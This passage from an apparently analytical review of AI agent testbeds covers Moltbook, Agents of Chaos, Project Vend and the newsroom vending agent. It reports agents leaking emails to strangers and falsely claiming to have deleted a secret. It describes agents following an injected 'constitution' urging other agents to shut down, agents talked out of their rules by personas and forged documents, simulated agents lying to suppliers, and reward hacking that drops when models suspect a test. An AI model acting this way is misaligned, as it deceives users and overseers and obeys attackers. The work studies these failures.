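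Another study that Li cites found that about a third of all messages were copies of a few viral templates. This looks like the convergence that Ganesh and colleagues found in groups of cooperating agents, but the cause may be different, because a spammer can post the same template from a hundred accounts without any agent influencing another.

### How much the agents interacted

Moltbook's agents rarely held conversations. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and the study of copied messages found that more than 93% of comments got no reply. When one agent commented on another's post, the other almost never did the same in return. Li puts this reciprocity at one twenty-third of the level in human social networks. 張 (2026), in *AI代理2026社交網絡*, a Taiwanese news article, gives 3.8% for Moltbook and 10% to 30% for people, only a three- to eightfold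 gap. The size of the gap evidently depends on how reciprocity is measured and which human network is used for comparison.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that activity on Moltbook may be "largely a thin simulacrum of human online behavior". De Marzo and his co-authors instead emphasise that, as on human forums, a few agents did most of the posting, a few posts got most of the attention, and interest in a post faded with time. These findings are compatible, because a forum can have a few popular posters and many ignored posts even if no one holds a conversation. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

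The lack of replies on Moltbook contrasts with the response on Microsoft's internal network, where one false accusation drew 299 comments. Agents on Microsoft's network had reputations to protect, which may have given them more reason to join an argument. Moltbook also had far more posts for each agent to choose from.

Moltbook's agents mostly interacted with whatever the site showed them, like the shopping agents in *CAVEAT* that bought from the first page. 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through the feed of new posts. But Moltbook gave agents instructions on how to browse, so this may reflect the site's design more than a habit of the models.

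### Telling an agent's posts from its owner's

Posts about machine consciousness, a lobster-themed religion and the end of humanity made Moltbook famous. The early study *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treated the interaction as being among agents only. But an owner could tell an agent exactly what to write, and the post would look the same as one the agent came up with itself.

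Li tried to use timing to distinguish posts that agents made on their own from posts that people prompted. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook, and the agent decides whether to post, but a person can prompt it at any time. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap.

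Suppose one agent posts at gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another at gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Both average four hours, but the first has a coefficient of about 0.2 and the second 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced:

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
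| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These shares cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, out of 55,932 in the data.

The method probably misses many autonomous agents. If an agent wakes on schedule and posts with probability *p* each time, its coefficient averages √(1 − *p*) over a long run. An agent that posts half the time would score about 0.71 and count as unclear, even though nobody prompted it. An agent would have to post more than three quarters of the times it woke to score below 0.5.

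By the same formula, an agent with a steady schedule shouldn't score much above 1.0, so a high score is better evidence that something disturbed the schedule, though the disturbance could be an outage. An agent with eight four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap scores about 1.6, so the classification works only if the analyst excludes gaps caused by Moltbook's shutdown.

Li used the shutdown to check the method. Every owner had to log their agent in again afterwards, so agents with attentive owners should have returned first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. (The overall figure differs from the 54.8% above for unclear reasons.) The result supports the idea that irregular agents had more active owners, but it doesn't show that those owners wrote the posts. Promotional wording, which Li expected to be another sign of human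 influence, was not significantly associated with timing.

Li also traced six viral topics to the agents that started them, and none was clearly autonomous. This is weaker evidence of human involvement than it sounds, because if only 15.3% of agents count as autonomous, six agents chosen at random would include none of them about 37% of the time. More direct evidence comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook.

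The AI Village had a milder version of this problem. Viewers helped its agents raise money in 2025, but AI Digest has a record of what the viewers wrote in the chat. Moltbook has only the posts, and the instructions behind them are on thousands of owners' computers. Without those instructions, nobody can tell what share of the posts the agents came up with on their own, or compare how different companies' models behaved.

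### What became of Moltbook

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). In a post quoted by The Decoder, a Meta executive attributed the company's interest to a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry would make it harder for one person to pass as a thousand independent agents, but it wouldn't show whether the owner or the agent had written a post.

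Moltbook is still running, but most of its early participants left quickly. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison with Reddit, found that activity peaked in the second week. Tens of thousands of agents were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds for three months or more. The agents that stayed may be unusual, so later data from the site may not represent the agents that made it famous.

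### Six agents with email and a command line

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up a smaller network that they could observe in much more detail. They gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual computers, email accounts and persistent memories, and let them run commands and change their own instructions. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and shared one chat server, while the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to break the agents however they liked.

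Something went wrong in ten of the paper's eleven main cases. In the remaining case, one Claude agent taught another how to download research papers. The agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners. One agent, Ash, gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Another refused to give a social security number, but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the whole email that contained it.

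Agents also reported success when they had failed. A researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it reset its email program and announced that the secret was gone. The message was still in the online mailbox, and Ash could no longer use its email. In their discussion, Shapira and colleagues say Ash deleted the owner's "entire mail server", but by their own account it removed only the setup on its own machine.

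Some attacks lasted or spread. One researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. He later added "holidays" with harmful instructions, which Ash followed by trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash also shared the document with another agent without being asked. In a separate test, two agents told to answer each other kept talking for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words, so the cost was small, but nothing in their instructions would have ended the exchange.

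The spread of the constitution resembles the chain of disclosures on Microsoft's network. In other cases, agents resisted suspicious instructions. One agent refused to post a fake system update that hid instructions for other agents, and also ignored similar instructions in an image. When a researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug then warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira became more cautious. The two agents ran on the same model but reacted differently, much as the two Opus 4.5 agents in the AI Village took on different social roles.

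Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible, not how often they occurred, and they didn't record every failed attack. Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded by changing his display name and opening a new private chat. The attempts weren't counted, so the success rate is unknown. The models also can't be compared, because their agents faced different people and attacks.

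People started most of the agents' actions, even some that looked spontaneous. In one incident, two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and an owner panicked and took one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. Shapira and colleagues discovered this from the chat logs, which they have published. They had no such record for a Moltbook post in which an unknown agent put Ash on its "arrests" list for stealing credentials. The post has since disappeared, and nobody knows which model wrote it or whether a person asked for it.

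### The shop in Anthropic's office

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

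A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery date before quoting either, which led to higher prices and more realistic delivery promises. Li and colleagues' scaffold for shopping agents, which requires a check before paying, helped in a similar way.

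Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks Cash had the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. The two also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

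Employees could still mislead both agents. Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, then announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until another employee told them that US law forbids such contracts.

### The vending machine in a newsroom

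In November 2025, Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* test the agent in its newsroom. Journalist Joanna Stern described the result in an article that To Vima republished. The first version followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it, but stopped following them after nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One journalist used more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. After another cited an invented company rule, it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

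The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, with Cash in charge, and refused discounts for a while. Then a journalist produced forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Cash's authority. Cash accepted them after discussing them with Claudius, and everything was free again.

The Soviet story resembles the ploys in the coffee-bean game, which led some sellers to accept a loss. The forged minutes worked on the newsroom agents, while invented awards and reviews had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5 in Magentic Marketplace. However, the marketplace agent was a buyer that read a fixed description, and the newsroom agents were sellers facing dozens of people who could learn from each failure and try again. Anthropic also said that the newsroom model had fewer safeguards than its public one, and that long conversations may have crowded out the agents' instructions.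 Together, the results suggest that agents can resist a few fixed tactics much more easily than they can resist determined people for weeks.

In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, later Claude models lied to suppliers and avoided refunds, whereas the agent running the real shop gave them too freely. This difference is hard to interpret, because newer models may be tougher, or people in an office may be better at getting concessions than simulated customers. Running the same model in both settings would help separate these explanations.

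The newsroom test also lacked some basic records. The machine had no sensors or locks and relied on customers' honesty and a makeshift security camera. Its losses could therefore include stolen snacks as well as gifts and bad purchases. Stern's article describes the tricks that worked but gives no count of the ones that failed.

### How much agents trade with each other

Neither shop involved trade between agents from different companies. The customers were people, and Claudius looked up suppliers on websites built for people. In Anthropic's office, a human had to check each purchase. Claudius and Cash negotiated with each other, but they worked for the same business.

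Alice's agent could buy her flautas in three ways. It could fill in the order form on the restaurant's website, as a person would. It could send the order through a connection built for agents, with ordinary software returning a fixed price. Or it could deal with a restaurant's agent that answers questions and decides what to offer. Magentic Marketplace simulates only the third kind of trade, but a company could call all three "agentic commerce".

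It is not established how much agents from different companies now trade with each other. In Project Deal, agents bought and sold real goods for people, but all of them were Claude models in a market that Anthropic ran. The adoption figures for A2A and MCP don't count deals between different companies' agents.

Tools for agent markets are multiplying. 張 reports that Mastercard has introduced a system for recording what people authorise their agents to do, and that China approved seven national standards in June 2026 for connecting agents from different makers. The article also describes a small test platform with 135 active agents, where agents had checked each other's claims 7,502 times but made only 15 contracts with each other. These details need confirmation, since the article gives the wrong launch date for Moltbook. Even if they are correct, contracts on a test platform don't show that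 a market works.

A useful count would cover completed sales in which one company's agent chose the purchase and another company's agent set or negotiated the terms. No single party is likely to have all the records needed. A payment company can see that an agent authorised $10.50, but may not know whether another agent or an ordinary web page set that price. The restaurant's platform may have a record of the conversation without knowing which model Alice's agent ran on. The operator of Alice's agent knows its model and instructions, but not what the restaurant's agent offered other customers.

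Until those records are combined, researchers can't check whether live agents take the first offer as often as simulated ones, or measure what weaker agents lose. A payment company and a few agent operators could start by matching a random sample of a thousand purchases, with customers' names removed, and reporting how many had an agent on each side.

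## When test results carry over to open ecosystems

Because there is no count of live trades, most claims about open ecosystems rest on testbed results. Testbeds can support some kinds of claims better than others.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a restaurant's agent in a simulated market invents a hygiene certificate, and a customer's agent believes it and pays. Unless a fault in the simulation caused the purchase, one properly recorded case proves that an agent can fall for a false certificate, even though the market is small and the restaurant imaginary.

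Estimating how often agents fall for forged certificates requires a count of all attempts, including failures, and a fair sample of forgeries and customers. If one forged certificate fools 15 of 60 customers' agents, the rate is 25% for that certificate and those customers, but a different forgery might fool 5 or 50 of the same agents.

A researcher may also claim that one model resists forgeries better than another, or that a new marketplace rule reduces them. Either claim requires a larger experiment, and comparing models requires testing both on the same forgeries. About 72 purchases are enough to measure a rate near 25% to within 10 percentage points either way. But an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that accepts 20% of forgeries and one that accepts 30% requires nearly 300 purchases per model.

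The hardest claim to support is a forecast of what will happen in a real ecosystem. It requires both a sound test result and good reasons to think the ecosystem resembles the test.

Comparisons between models are harder to establish than rates, but they often carry over better. If the simulated forgeries are more convincing than real ones, the test will overstate how often both models are fooled, but the more careful model may still be fooled less often. Rankings can also change with the test conditions, as in Magentic Marketplace, where a longer list of search results moved GPT-5 from first place to fourth.

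### What a forecast assumes

Suppose agents in a testbed buy misdescribed goods in 15% of purchases, and someone forecasts about 15% for an open ecosystem. The forecast has six premises:

- The tested models and scaffolds resemble the ones that companies deploy.
- The ecosystem has a similar mix of models.
- Stakes and incentives are similar.
- People, payment rules and reputation work in the same way.
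- Participants adapt as they would outside.
- Agents behave the same when they suspect a test.

If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being close enough to the truth, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. Real premises aren't independent, and a false one may make little difference to a particular result. But a forecaster has to check each of them, and the main testbeds are strong in different places:

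| Testbed | Who supplied the agents | Mix of models | Runs | Goods | Could agents learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia contest | 25 teams (scaffolds only) | One model | One contest, two rounds | Synthetic | Teams could practise beforehand |
| MIT-led negotiation contest | 253 people (prompts only) | One model | About 120,000 negotiations | Synthetic | Not between negotiations |
| Magentic Marketplace | Researchers | Probably one model per market | Five per condition | Synthetic | No |
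| The Crash | Researchers | One model for all firms | Three per condition | Synthetic | From the last few days |
| *BazaarBench* | Researchers | Usually two models | One per combination | Synthetic, based on eBay listings | From their own history |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Andon Labs | Several developers | Four in the latest series | Synthetic | Over a simulated year |
| *Emergence World* | Researchers | Four developers in one of five worlds | One reported per world | Synthetic | Over 15 simulated days |
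| Project Deal | Anthropic | One or two Claude models | Four parallel markets | Real | At most within one week |
| AI Village | AI Digest | Several developers | One continuous run | Some real | From written memories |

No testbed in the table combines several developers' models, real goods and many runs.

### Models, scaffolds and the mix

The 2025 test results may not carry over to current agents, because newer models have replaced most of those tested, and a company that sells a shopping agent will probably give it a more careful scaffold than a research prototype has. The results could still apply where, for example, a small restaurant keeps a cheap old model for years. Researchers can also rerun an open-source testbed whenever a new model appears, but until someone does, the 2025 rates describe only the models tested that year.

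The mix is harder to match because nobody knows what it will be, and a single newcomer can change the results. When Qwen3 joined the six models in Kim and colleagues' simulated market, Kimi K2.5 kept its 29.4% of traffic, while Llama 3.3 fell from 14.4% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 rose from last to third among the original six. The bottom four models were at most 11 choices apart out of 500, so their new order may be due to chance, but Llama's loss is too large for that. A forecast that every incumbent would lose the same share would have been wrong about both Kimi and Llama.

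Researchers don't need to guess the exact mix of models in an open ecosystem if a result holds across many mixes. They could run the same market with models from one, two and four developers, change the proportions, and report the range of results. If agents bought misdescribed goods 12% to 17% of the time in all of them, a forecast of 15% would be fairly safe from errors about the mix. If the range were 3% to 50%, the forecaster would have to find out who was using which model.

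### Stakes, rules and reputation

Synthetic money doesn't necessarily make a test unrealistic, because a model given the same prompt, messages and tools receives the same text whether or not the money is real. When an agent pays $25 for a $10 meal, a simulated customer loses nothing and a real one overpays, but the agent isn't spending its own money in either case.

Real stakes change what the people behind the agents do. A restaurant owner who loses $500 in a week will rewrite the prompt, pay for a better model or turn the agent off, and a swindler who gains $500 will run more agents. A test with synthetic goods can therefore be a reasonable guide to how an agent performs when it first enters a market, but a poor one after several months, when people have had time to make these changes.

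Rules are a more serious difference. Magentic Marketplace, for example, has no refunds or reviews, and no person approves a purchase. Researchers can add such rules to the software, and a marketplace without them shows what they would need to prevent. Both points help someone designing a marketplace, but they don't help a forecaster unless the simulated rules work like the real ones.

Evidence from chatbots suggests that small differences of this kind can produce large errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. It had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model, then counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", a form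 of reward hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The researchers then separated two possible causes of the errors: the conversations came from users of an older model, and the simulated environment differed from the real one, for instance in how tools behaved. The largest errors came mostly from the differences in environment. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. A simulation can get far more wrong in a market than in a chat window, including delivery, card disputes and ratings.

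### Participants that adapt

The businesses in Magentic Marketplace never changed their strategy, although real ones would copy whatever won orders. This difference matters most for results about manipulation, because attackers keep the tricks that work. But builders adapt too, so an open ecosystem does not always turn out worse than its test. If attackers find a new trick every month and builders block it within a day, losses could be lower than in a simulation where neither side learns.

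Tournaments and long simulations let some of this happen. It would be better to run a market for several rounds, let the operators revise their prompts between rounds, and report how the result changes. If a rate is still changing in the tenth round, it isn't yet a reliable forecast.

### Agents that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion or recognition that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for it before release. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee agents are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according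 to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

The 96% figure comes from one model in one test, which wasn't a market. A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't show how often the model acted differently as a result. A forecaster would also need the rate for ordinary use, which isn't given.

A calculation shows why the missing rate matters. Suppose a seller's agent misdescribes its goods in 30% of deals when it doesn't suspect a test and in 10% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test deals, researchers will measure a rate of 10.8%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of deals in a real market, the rate there will be 29%. But if it is habitually suspicious and suspects a test in 90% of real deals too, the rate will be 12%, close to what the researchers measured.

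Suspecting a test can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put models in a situation built to tempt them to cheat, then added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

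Models don't always behave better in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In these situations, an agent partway through a long task came across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. True and false descriptions moved the score in opposite directions.

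This may explain why one added line worked on Fable 5.2, since that line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The models and tasks differed too, so the two results don't settle whether this is the reason. For markets, they suggest that an agent's behavior depends on what it thinks is being tested, as well as on whether it suspects a test. An agent may describe its goods scrupulously if it thinks a simulated market tests honesty, but lie to suppliers if it thinks the market tests business skill.

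cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar complaint about how Anthropic reports on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, the model's internal state apparently linked test awareness to a substantive choice. Readers still can't tell whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

More realistic tests are a partial answer. When Williams and colleagues built their simulation from real conversations, the model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as it did in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. A market testbed could also start from real orders, with customers' names removed. That would make the orders more realistic, but a two-week market full of implausibly similar restaurants might still reveal that it was a test.

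### What older market simulations teach

Economists and computer scientists simulated markets long before language models could trade in them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission recently judged such simulations not mature enough to guide its policy, according to *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2026). Ratliff-Crain and colleagues tried to rebuild one of the most influential simulations, a model that Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman published in 2016.

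Wah and Wellman modeled one share trading on two exchanges, with a delay, or latency, before news of prices on one reaches the other. If a seller on one exchange asks $10.00 and a buyer on the other offers $10.02, and neither has heard about the other yet, a faster trader can buy at $10.00, sell at $10.02 and keep the two cents. Wah and Wellman found that this practice, called latency arbitrage, left ordinary traders worse off, while splitting the market between exchanges had mixed effects.

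Ratliff-Crain and colleagues couldn't reproduce the results using only the paper, because it left out details of how the program worked. Code that the original team had released with a later paper didn't produce the published numbers either. When Ratliff-Crain and colleagues combined the paper and the code, most measures moved in the same direction as in the original, but the numbers still differed whenever the model included a delay.

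In the replication, the main conclusions also depended on one detail of the traders' behaviour, which the original paper calls a "greedy strategy". Under another reading of that rule, splitting the market made trades faster in every experiment and left traders better off in most of them. Duffin and Cartlidge had earlier replicated a simpler version of the model and also reached different conclusions after changing the traders' strategy.

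These traders followed rules that a programmer can write down completely. Wah and Wellman ran each experiment 50,000 times, whereas most of the agent testbeds in the table have one to five runs per condition. A language-model trader also depends on a prompt, a scaffold and a model version that its developer may withdraw. If one trading rule can reverse the conclusion about a whole market, a sentence in a prompt probably can too. Magentic Marketplace doesn't specify which model ran its businesses, and a replication would need that detail.

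Ratliff-Crain and colleagues use three standards for a successful replication, taken from earlier work by Robert Axtell and others. The strictest requires identical numbers, the next requires statistically indistinguishable results, and the weakest requires only that the same changes move the results in the same direction. Agent testbeds will rarely achieve identical numbers. Statistical agreement is possible, but only if the original researchers publish the spread of their results as well as the averages. Agreement in direction is enough to support a claim that one rule works better than another, but not a specific percentage.

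Replication is still worth attempting. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues mention a project that tried to reproduce 18 simulation models using a standard format for describing them, and at least partly succeeded with 15.

### How far results depend on the model

In a simulation with artificial customers, the choice of model can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated people to test products for companies and reran some of the studies on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

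One study tested an assistant for drivers using 50 simulated drivers, each in two versions that differed only in whether they volunteered their preferences or gave them only when asked. When the driver wanted to cancel a stop, volunteering preferences helped the assistant satisfy them on all three models, with gains of 18 to 44 percentage points. A company deciding whether its assistant should ask more questions would therefore reach the same conclusion with any of the models, but it might not if it required a gain of at least 30 points. In another task, adding a stop for breakfast, even the direction of some effects may have depended on the model, and the researchers don't claim that it held.

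Prices could behave in the same way. If buyers on one model always paid $2 more than buyers on another, both simulations might rank the same restaurant as cheapest, but a meal forecast to sell for $10 in one would be forecast to sell for $12 in the other. A testbed run on a single model can't show which of its results would shift like this on a different model.

The description of the customers also mattered. In a study of a contract for business clients, simulated clients with detailed personalities accepted a version with new payment and liability terms more often than one that changed only the liability terms, by 17.25 percentage points. When the researchers left out the personalities, clients simulated by GPT favoured the liability-only version by 15.5 points. Other parts of the prompt changed too, so the missing personalities may not be the whole cause. Customers in Magentic Marketplace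 have little more than an order, and it would be worth checking whether its results hold when they also have habits, patience and a favourite restaurant.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because all three models may have learned the same mistaken idea of how drivers or clients behave. Zhu and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test with real users.

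### First-proposal bias as a worked case

Magentic Marketplace shows that agents can favour the first proposal they receive, and this finding doesn't depend on any assumption about real markets. How often they do so is less certain, because the estimate is based on few purchases and the proposals may have been equally good.

Comparisons between the models are even weaker. The widest gap is between nine first proposals out of 15 and all 15. Two equally biased models would differ that much about 2% of the time, but eight models make 28 pairs, so the widest gap has a good chance of being this large even if all eight are equally biased.

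Nearly every premise of a forecast for a live market is doubtful. The models and scaffolds are old, the simulated customers lost nothing by waiting, and sellers, builders and platforms would all adapt. A smaller worry is that the agents suspected a test. An agent that thought researchers were grading its shopping would have more reason to compare prices, so suspicion would, if anything, make the measured bias too low.

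The mix of models would matter even if no agent adapted. Suppose careful agents take the first offer 30% of the time and careless ones 95%. If careful agents place 70% of the orders, the market-wide rate is 49.5%. If they place only 30%, it is 75.5%. A forecaster who knew both agents' rates exactly could still be off by 26 percentage points by assuming the wrong mix.

The evidence supports a modest forecast that some live agents will take an early offer when a better one is seconds away, and that this will be more common among cheap models in simple scaffolds. It isn't enough to estimate what percentage of the time this will happen.

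### What would help most

Adding more runs is the easiest improvement, and the most urgent one for testbeds with a single reported run per condition. But it reduces only the error caused by chance differences between runs. Suppose models typically differ from each other by 20 percentage points on some measure, while chance moves a single run by 5. A hundred runs on one model would measure that model to within about half a point, but the result would typically be off by about 20 points as an estimate for models in general. Five runs on each of five models would cut that error to about 9 points, with a quarter of the runs.

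Once a testbed has a handful of runs per condition, a limited budget is therefore better spent on swapping models than on repeating runs. In a simulated survey of workers by Zhu and colleagues, changing the model also altered the answers more than repeating the survey on the same model did. In a two-sided market, researchers should swap the models on each side separately, to tell whether a result comes from a gullible buyer or a persuasive seller.

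Open logs would let other people check what happened without paying for new runs. They should include every prompt, model version and message, as well as failed attempts. Logs from real use would be even more valuable, but OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally can't get them, because users' conversations are private. A public sample could partly substitute for these logs. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and the results were weaker but still informative. No comparable public dataset of purchases between different companies' agents appears to exist.

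The most direct way to test whether results carry over is to register a prediction before deployment and check it afterwards. Williams and colleagues came close to this with GPT-5.4, fixing their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where misbehaviour of a comparable kind rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, while a traditional test was right in 7. They had also registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat assuming no change from the previous model, but the results did not support it.

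Market researchers should hold themselves to the same standard. Before a company launches a new shopping agent, a testbed team could publish a prediction, for example that the agent will take the first offer in 20% to 30% of purchases where at least three suitable offers arrive within a minute and a later one is at least 10% cheaper than the first. The team would also register the rate for the company's previous agent as the forecast to beat. Matched records of a thousand such purchases would then be enough to measure the real rate to within about three percentage points.
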